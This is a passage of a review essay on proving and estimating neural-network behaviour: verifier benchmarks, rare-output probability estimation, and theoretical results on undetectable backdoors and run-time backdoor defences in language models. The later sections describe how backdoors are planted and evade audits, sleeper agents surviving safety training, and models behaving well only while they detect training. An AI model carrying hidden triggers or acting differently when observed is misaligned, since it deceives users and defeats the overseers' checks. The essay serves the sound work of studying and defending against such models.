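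These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a working circuit with a useless neuron added counts as another circuit, and many interpretations may differ in only one gate. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the researchers checked only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

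Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. The answer depends on the explanation's purpose. If the claim is only about the network's outputs in a domain, any circuit certified throughout that domain will do, because all such circuits give the same outputs. The choice of circuit matters when someone wants to edit the network. In the six-component example, a researcher who accepted {v₂, v₄} as the explanation would expect deleting v₁ to change nothing, but the network would then output 0 on every input.

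### Why some explanations are hard to compute

A verifier only checks a proposed explanation, so finding the best one also requires a search through the possible explanations. Bassan and colleagues study how hard this is for explanations made of input features, such as the patch of pixels that guarantees the label "dog". Finding the smallest such patch requires showing that there is a set of pixels that keeps the label the same for all values of the other pixels. For neural networks, this task is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem with this "there is … for all" structure. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Even for a decision tree, the task is NP-hard.

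Finding the smallest set of features that could change the answer is easier. It takes polynomial time for decision trees but is still NP-hard for neural networks. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to explain.

Requiring the label to stay the same only with high probability is a weaker condition, but it complicates the search for an explanation of a single input. Fixing another feature can lower the probability and so make the explanation worse. Suppose a model takes two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs 0 on (1, 0) and 1 on the other three pairs. If we fix neither feature when explaining the output on (1, 1), a random pair gets the same output with probability 3/4. Fixing the first feature at 1 leaves only (1, 0) and (1, 1), which lowers the probability to 1/2.

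An explanation can also be judged by its average over all four input pairs instead of on one pair. The average is the probability that a randomly chosen pair gets the same output as a second random pair that shares its fixed features. It is 0.625 with nothing fixed and 0.75 with the first input fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for any model, fixing another feature never lowers this average. A simple search can therefore remove features one at a time until it can't remove any more, and the result is guaranteed to contain no smaller set that would suffice.

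On a fixed dataset, this search takes polynomial time even for neural networks, while the corresponding task for a single input remains NP-hard. Explaining the whole model is easier only because the explanation has to hold on average.

An explanation that must work for every input is unique, but it contains every feature that ever affects the output. If an explanation only has to work on average, the number of different minimal explanations can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n features. The XOR network showed the same trade-off for circuits.

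Hadad and colleagues can compute a lower bound on the size of a certified circuit. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal ruins every circuit. A working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest selection of components that meets this requirement. On MNIST, some of the circuits they had already found were exactly this size, so they were as small as possible.

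This argument works only if adding components to a good circuit never makes it fail, which is false in the XOR example. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the circuit is certified against both input changes and ablation values, provided that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input. That is a strong assumption, because one input usually determines all the activations together.

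### How large a network verifiers can handle

The main public test of verifiers is an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 30 sets of problems, including these:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | Certify the safety of simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
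| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classify small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generate images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |

Verifiers may be able to prove little about a network even if it appears in the competition. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGGNet-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so they cover little of the network's behaviour. The transformers are much smaller. Attention is hard to bound, so their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow.

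Verifiers can time out even on networks trained to make robustness easy to prove. In one benchmark of such image classifiers, the leading verifier had 1,000 seconds per problem and ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, and on 14.3% for the worst network. This training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger changes, of up to 8/255 per pixel, classify only about 57% of these images correctly.

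Memory also limits these verifiers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take about 4 gigabytes, not counting anything the verifier adds. Splitting the work across two graphics processors cut the peak memory for such a network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. For deeper networks, this method made the verifier's bounds much looser. Another way of splitting the work left the bounds unchanged but saved only 34% to 39% of the memory.

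Researchers have tried to certify only language models far smaller than today's leading ones. Zhang and colleagues worked with GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, while leading models have thousands of times as many. They tried to certify its next-token prediction in tiny regions around 50 prompts. They succeeded on 45 when they compared the prediction only with the other top candidates, but on just 20 when they compared it with the full vocabulary. These results rely on an error estimate based on sampling, so they are not complete proofs.

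A bigger obstacle for language models is that the useful domains consist of separate strings. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of strings of up to n tokens grows like Vⁿ. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must try a number of strings proportional to the size of the domain in the worst case. A verifier that reads the weights avoids this limit, but bound propagation needs a continuous region, and a region large enough to contain every token embedding also contains the meaningless vectors in between. The paper recommends domains with a simple structure, such as all strings that fit a certain pattern. That could work for dates or commands in a fixed format, but nobody has such a pattern for everything a user might type.

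Verifiers can also be wrong. Most of them treat arithmetic as exact, while networks round their numbers when they run. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so the rules could count both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly. If its output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organizers can't use the result to penalize a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues also describe a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, which catches verifiers that "prove" false claims. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one.

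### Proving safety without a definition of harm

Proofs appeal to AI safety researchers because they cover inputs that an attacker might choose and no tester would think of. In 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a model of the world that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to that model.

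For some control systems, it is realistic to prove a claim about every input in a domain that matters in practice. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and produce a score for each of five possible instructions. Researchers have written ten properties that these networks should satisfy over ranges of those numbers. The Cersyve problems go further, covering every state within the system's limits.

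The main objection is that nobody can write such a property for the harm a language model might do. A verifier needs a formula, but whether a paragraph about viruses is harmful depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, which a formula about the model's output alone can't capture. If the formula also includes a model of the world, the proof is only as reliable as the world model's account of how people respond to text.

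Supporters can answer that safety doesn't require a general definition of harm. A power company can limit how far a network's plan may violate the physical constraints of the grid, and one of the competition's benchmarks does this. For an AI agent, a developer could specify which files it may change or which commands need approval. These guarantees would be valuable and are much easier to state than "do no harm", but they don't help with harm done through permitted actions, such as giving bad medical advice in an ordinary reply.

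A classifier could instead serve as the definition. The safeNLP benchmark uses two small classifiers, one for medical questions and one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector. The benchmark's designers collected rewordings of each sentence, found the smallest box containing their vectors, and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. They suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems.

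Such a proof rules out some ways of evading the filter, but it covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the model that produces the vectors. The vector for a new rewording may fall outside the box. The classifier may also be wrong about every vector in a box, in which case the proof establishes only that it makes the same mistake throughout.

AI may well make proofs easier to produce. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up verifier in the 2026 competition, in two months. But even a faster verifier needs a precise statement of the property to prove. That requirement seems to be a decisive objection to proving that a general chatbot is harmless, and a much weaker one to proving that a particular component stays within limits that engineers can write down.

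Certified circuits avoid the need for a definition in a different way, by using the network itself as the specification. The verifier proves that a simpler circuit behaves like the network, and a person then judges whether the circuit is acceptable. The competition's new format for stating properties can express comparisons between networks, which should make such proofs easier to attempt. The approach helps only if the circuit is simple enough for a person to judge and the region covered by the proof includes the inputs that matter.

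## Estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to sample

Nobody can yet run a verifier on a large language model, and we learn almost nothing from a million random prompts about an output that occurs once in a billion. Low-probability estimation is an attempt to improve on sampling without requiring a proof, often by using a network's internals to estimate the frequency of an output too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

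Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem for language models. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies the theory of AI alignment. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a program that returns 1 for outputs that show the behaviour and 0 for all others. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

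If the probability of a behaviour is far below 1/n, n random samples will almost always contain no examples of it. The result looks the same whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on behaviours whose true probabilities they could measure. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or Python code ending in a colon. They drew each input token independently. The behaviour was always the model giving one particular token the highest score as the next token. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

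### Searching for inputs and correcting for the search

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, which makes the rare output more common, and weights the results to correct for the change. If p(x) is the probability of x under D and t is the target token, then

The probability that M(x) = t when x is drawn from p equals the expected value of p(x)/q(x) × 1[M(x) = t] when x is drawn from q.

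The term in square brackets is 1 when the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Suppose only one input produces t, and its probability under D is 10⁻⁸. If q yields this input half the time, each sample of it contributes 10⁻⁸/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the sum. The other half of the samples contribute 0, so the average is 10⁻⁸, the true probability of t.

The difficulty is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton's first method treats each position in the input separately:

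qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

Here sᵢ is a gradient-based estimate of how much a token at position i raises the target's score, and a smaller T gives more weight to tokens with a higher sᵢ. This fails if, for example, the target's score is high only when the last two tokens are the same, because no token raises the score on its own.

Their second method uses the target's score on the whole input, M_t(x):

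q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score. Wu and Hilton adapted the steps of the walk from a method for finding jailbreaks. Both kinds of importance sampling give an estimate of zero unless at least one sampled input produces the target.

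### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without an example of it. The method fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then estimates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the output.

The simplest version measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score. If this gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it must shrink by five standard deviations for the target to come first. Under a Gaussian distribution, the chance of that is about 3 in 10 million.

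Wu and Hilton's more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. Part a lies along one chosen direction, and b is the rest. Running the model on n inputs gives n of each part, and combining every a with every b gives n² artificial activations. The estimate is

(1/n²) × the number of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ makes t the top token.

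With 65,536 runs, there are about 4.3 billion pairs. Suppose the target wins only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual on one input in 10,000. The runs will contain about 6.6 unusual values of each part, which combine into about 43 successful pairs. Dividing by 4.3 billion gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸.

This estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If the unusual values occur together a hundred times as often as independence implies, the true probability is 10⁻⁶. The original runs would still have a 94% chance of containing no such input, so the researcher would probably see no sign that the estimate was a hundred times too low.

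### How accurate the estimates were

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The score is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
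| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk did better in the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. Even so, its score of 1.48 is no better than that of a method that overestimates every probability by a factor of about 11. Many more samples improved quadratic logit decomposition only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem.

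Even these scores overstate how well the methods would work in practice. An estimate of zero would have an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in a real application. They repeated the comparison without rescaling, using a penalty that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while quadratic logit decomposition gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

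Parulekar and Liu also tried reaching the rare event in stages. Their method finds a score that only some of the sampled activations exceed, generates new activations above that score, and repeats this with a higher score. If one activation in ten passes at each of nine stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates were too high.

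A safety team might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates the probability, but a method that does so on these tiny models may not do so on others. Both methods can also count activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

### Rare answers from larger models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to a different source of rarity, the random choice of output tokens. It estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. The method changes the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples 1,000 answers, and reweights them to correct for this change. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was greater for rarer behaviour.

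Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They use its internal representations to judge which partial answers are most likely to become harmful, and sample more continuations of those. Their tests included modern large models. Such an estimate can be useful when someone already suspects a particular query, but it applies only to that query.

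Importance sampling can also miss part of the event, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose a model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁹ and another with probability 10⁻⁶, but the altered model produces only the first kind often enough to appear in the samples. Repeated estimates will then agree on about 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too low. The formula is still correct on average, but only because a very rare sample with an enormous weight would make up the difference.

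### Heuristic arguments

Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's tests, but they remained interested in methods that don't have to find an example of the behaviour. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that output.

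The Alignment Research Center calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument, or heuristic explanation. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an estimator that assumes by default that there is no structure, and makes a best guess from whatever structure someone has pointed out. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we estimate that one in ten is a zero.

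The bounds in compact proofs had to allow for small errors all adding up in the worst direction. A heuristic argument can assume that these errors mostly cancel out unless there is a known reason they wouldn't. But new information can overturn the resulting estimate, which can't happen to a valid proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how many samples this approach could save. Suppose a program classifies an output as catastrophic exactly when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the combined probability directly would take about 10¹⁸.

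If two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹². If all three do, it rises to 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the original figure. Samples of each condition on its own would look the same in both of these cases as in the original one.

The center calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it does not rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a function has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because only 100 outputs are known and there is no explanation of why the others should be similar.

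Such an estimator does not have to generalize from a dataset to all inputs, as most interpretability claims do. But its starting estimate is also an assumption about untested inputs, and in this example that assumption could be badly wrong. To correct the assumption, the estimator needs an explanation of the function's structure. The center expects explanations of real networks to be too complicated for people to understand, so an algorithm would have to use them.

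### Estimating from weights at the cost of sampling

Since 2025, the center has judged its methods by whether they can compete with sampling. If the model's output has variance V, averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error of V/N. The center conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well with about the same computation, given a suitable explanation that is about as long as the network's weights or shorter. An explanation could meet this requirement for a single question by stating the answer, so the full conjecture requires one explanation to work on average across many randomly chosen questions about the network.

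The first results in 2025 were for mathematical problems such as estimating how much of a sphere lies on the correct side of several random planes. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then proved a result for neural networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from the weights, without running the network on any input.

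The algorithm describes the distribution of activations at each layer by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

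For networks of width n and fixed depth, the algorithm provably reaches a small enough squared error ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

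The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a small probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities around 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about 2 in 10,000.

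This result is impressive, but it applies to untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks the simplest departures from a Gaussian distribution, while much more complicated departures may matter in a trained network. The center hopes to give the estimator advice about these more complicated departures and to update that advice at each step of training. The problem is not solved for random networks either. In June 2026, the center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms and acknowledged that the existing ones "break down as the depth grows".

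Critics doubt that anyone can find the necessary explanations. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that explaining anything interesting requires deciding which parts of a model's behaviour deserve the most effort, and that nobody knows how to do this. A later reply says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has changed its plan, which no longer seems to need this step. Even if so, the plan still depends on turning learned structure into useful advice. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June 2026, an ARC researcher admits that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

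### When a tiny probability is nearly as useful as "never"

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution D. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If D is today's user traffic, a correct estimate of the probability of bad behaviour may be close to zero, and it would not help predict what happens in 2032. Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour in a large deployment from a small evaluation, and they hope that past queries will represent future ones. They suggest updating the forecast as new queries arrive during deployment.

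Wu and Hilton propose choosing a distribution D broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive. The definition of a catastrophe would then have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident on a strange input.

A small failure probability under D is less useful the more deployment differs from D. Suppose the failure probability under D is p, and no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as under D. Then the failure rate in deployment is at most Kp, and the chance of any failure in n queries is at most nKp. If p is 10⁻¹⁵ and K is 10, the chance of any failure in a trillion queries is at most 1%. For most practical purposes, that is nearly as good as a proof that the model never fails. By the rule of three, showing by sampling that p is at most 10⁻¹⁵ would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ tests without a failure.

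An attacker removes the limit on K by sending the same prompt every time. If D makes all 3 × 10²³ strings from the earlier five-token trigger example equally likely, a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ allows about 300 million failing strings, and the attacker needs only one. As with the accuracy bounds from compact proofs, ruling out every failing string for a deterministic model requires showing that the failure probability is lower than the probability of a single string.

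A heuristic argument can easily produce an estimate that small, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the argument's assumptions. If someone has planted a trigger that the estimator has no information about, the default assumption that there is no further structure could give the same tiny estimate as for a clean model. The center's researchers hope to avoid this by recording structure as it forms during training, though an auditor who receives only the finished weights has no such record. They think the record is necessary because, in principle, someone could scramble a model's weights so thoroughly that no feasible analysis would reveal how it works.

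## Claims that a model has no hidden trigger

The claim that a model has no backdoor is universal in two ways, because it covers every possible trigger and every behaviour that a trigger might set off. An auditor usually knows neither. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored language model as a rule with two cases. For a prompt x, the probability of an output y is

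p_T(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_B(y | x) otherwise,

where p_B is the model's normal behaviour and p_T is the planted behaviour. A test on prompts that don't contain T measures only p_B, so a clean model with the same normal behaviour would get the same results.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank checks the model's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company has arranged for the model to approve any application that contains a slight, secret change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells the secret to applicants. The applications the bank kept back almost never contain this change, so the model looks as accurate as promised.

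Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors after standard safety training, and that adversarial training made those backdoors harder to detect.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They compare two ways of training a classifier. The honest method returns a classifier h. The dishonest method returns a classifier h′ and a secret key, and whoever has the key can change any input slightly to get a different answer from h′. The backdoor is undetectable if

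|P(A(h′) = 1) − P(A(h) = 1)| is negligible for every efficient test A,

where A outputs 1 to flag a model, and "efficient" means that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. A scanner that flags 1% of honestly trained models would therefore flag almost exactly 1% of these backdoored ones.

If an auditor can only run a classifier, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any model without the auditor being able to detect it. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even an auditor who can query both the original model and the backdoored version has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. Behavioural tests therefore can't establish that a model has no backdoor, but this proof does not cover auditors who read the weights.

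For auditors who have the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs cover only two simple designs: a learning method called random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. In both, the dishonest trainer runs the standard algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices and random graphs are hard to solve.

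These results also limit verifiers. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If the method has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can use it to produce a classifier that can be fooled on every input, and no efficient program can tell the two kinds apart. A sound verifier never certifies the vulnerable kind, so if it is also efficient, it must fail to certify nearly all the robust classifiers too. Otherwise, it could be used to tell the two kinds apart.

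Later proofs cover more networks. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover networks trained by any method, provided the trainer then obfuscates the network. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what it computes. They extend the result to language models under a further assumption. Their construction is purely theoretical, and an auditor could refuse to approve an obfuscated model.

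Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers.
- In the remaining layers taken together, small changes to the input can't cause very large changes to the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

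The honest and backdoored networks then have almost the same probability distribution. The distance between the two is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no test can separate them by more than that, however much computation it uses. Anyone with the backdoor's key can take any input and find a different one that the network treats as nearly identical.

| Result | Networks covered | What the auditor has | What the proof of undetectability assumes |
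|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, using signatures | Any | The ability to run the model | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, using random numbers | Two simple designs | Full weights and training data, limited computation | Hard lattice or graph problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, if obfuscated after training | Full weights, limited computation | One-way functions and secure obfuscation |
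| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Full weights, unlimited computation | No cryptographic assumption |

The result of Bogdanov and colleagues implies that nearly all the honest networks must also contain pairs of inputs that they wrongly treat as almost identical, because honest and backdoored networks are so alike. The universal claim that no such pair exists is therefore false for both kinds. The only difference is that somebody knows how to find the pairs in the backdoored network, which is a fact about the trainer and not about the weights.

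These theorems rule out any efficient method that detects backdoors in all neural networks. None of them covers a language model trained in the ordinary way, so they don't show that a backdoor in such a model would be undetectable.

### Judging each input as it arrives

A defender who can't check the whole model in advance can instead check each input as it arrives, for example by using a probe as a monitor. The defender then has to establish that this particular input does not set off a backdoor, rather than that no input does.

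*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and a clean function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of D.
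4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to decide which.

The trigger has to be random because the defender's task could otherwise be impossible. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an f that outputs 1 only on the trigger, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, and an unrelated random input.

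With unlimited computation, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender's best chance of winning is 1 − Θ(VC × ε), or ½ if that is larger, where Θ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the proof shows that the defender can have at least a 98.5% chance of winning.

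In the winning strategy, the defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's outputs and checks whether the two functions give the same output on the input in question. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs on which the attacker changed the output, so the new function reproduces only the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If an efficient algorithm can learn functions in the class, the defence is also efficient.

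Some defences are much faster than learning. A decision tree branches on one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf at depth 20 or more is therefore at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose the attacker can change the answer on at most one input in a trillion. If the trigger reaches depth a in the clean tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits tested along both paths. These inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of the total, so a + b must be at least 40. Because the trigger is random, a is almost always below 20, which makes b more than 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches depth 20 or more. This requires looking only at how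 the function computes its answer on that input, without any other examples. Interpretability researchers would like a similar defence for neural networks.

Assuming one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no such defence works efficiently for all polynomial-size circuits. Even a defender who has the complete circuit and the trigger can't do noticeably better than random guessing. Trained language models may be easier to defend than the worst possible circuit, but no one has proved this. Christiano and colleagues left open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable.

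Real attackers also choose their triggers, so the random draw is a strong assumption. Hilton explained in his talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) that the work was also motivated by the possibility of an AI system that behaves well only while it detects that it is in training. The assumption suits that case better, because nobody would have chosen the trigger. However, ARC's post of the same title acknowledges that the results are limited by the strength of the analogy.

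Run-time checks protect only people who use them, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't make others run them. These checks can also examine a model's actions instead of its prompts. For example, *SilentCall* (2026) studies AI agents with a backdoor that an ordinary date triggers, and proposes defences that inspect the agents' tool calls.

### Backdoors installed through poisoned labels

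Some backdoors respond to a general rule, such as a writing style or a sentence structure, so blocking one trigger leaves many others that still work. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker could install such a rule by poisoning the training data and still make it infeasible for a defender to discover.

Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. Kaneko considers attacks in which V affects training only through the labels of the examples. Triggered examples have the attacker's chosen response, and the rest have normal ones. Suppose the attacker runs a training procedure on a labelled sample S, and the resulting model misbehaves on triggers and almost nowhere else. Then

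h_S(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

is a good approximation of V. In other words, the procedure that installs the backdoor is also a way to learn the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and expect the same error rates. If no efficient method can learn V, then poisoning can't install it either.

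Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theorem. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the secret rule depended either on one position or on all 16. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the one-position rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. For the rule that used all 16 positions, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had partly memorized their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

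The theorem assumes a set of triggered examples, which is what an auditor most lacks. Kaneko says that reconstructing the rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. In the experiment with lists of numbers, half of all possible inputs were triggers. But if only one request in a billion contained a trigger, a defender would have to collect about ten trillion requests to get 10,000 triggered ones, and would still have to recognize them. The result is more useful after an attack, when investigators may already have examples and want to block the remaining triggers.

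Kaneko also tried getting examples from a tool that searches for triggers. For rules that required one or two particular strings to appear together, these examples were as good as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool's search aimed at the attacker's exact response, an advantage an auditor would not normally have.

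The theorem does not conflict with the undetectable backdoors, because those attackers tamper with the random numbers used in training or construct the weights directly, rather than relying on labels. Kaneko points out that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic circuits directly into a transformer's weights, so the theorem does not cover their backdoor either.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

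In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs. Their methods build on a technique from the 1980s for correcting programs that are wrong on some inputs.

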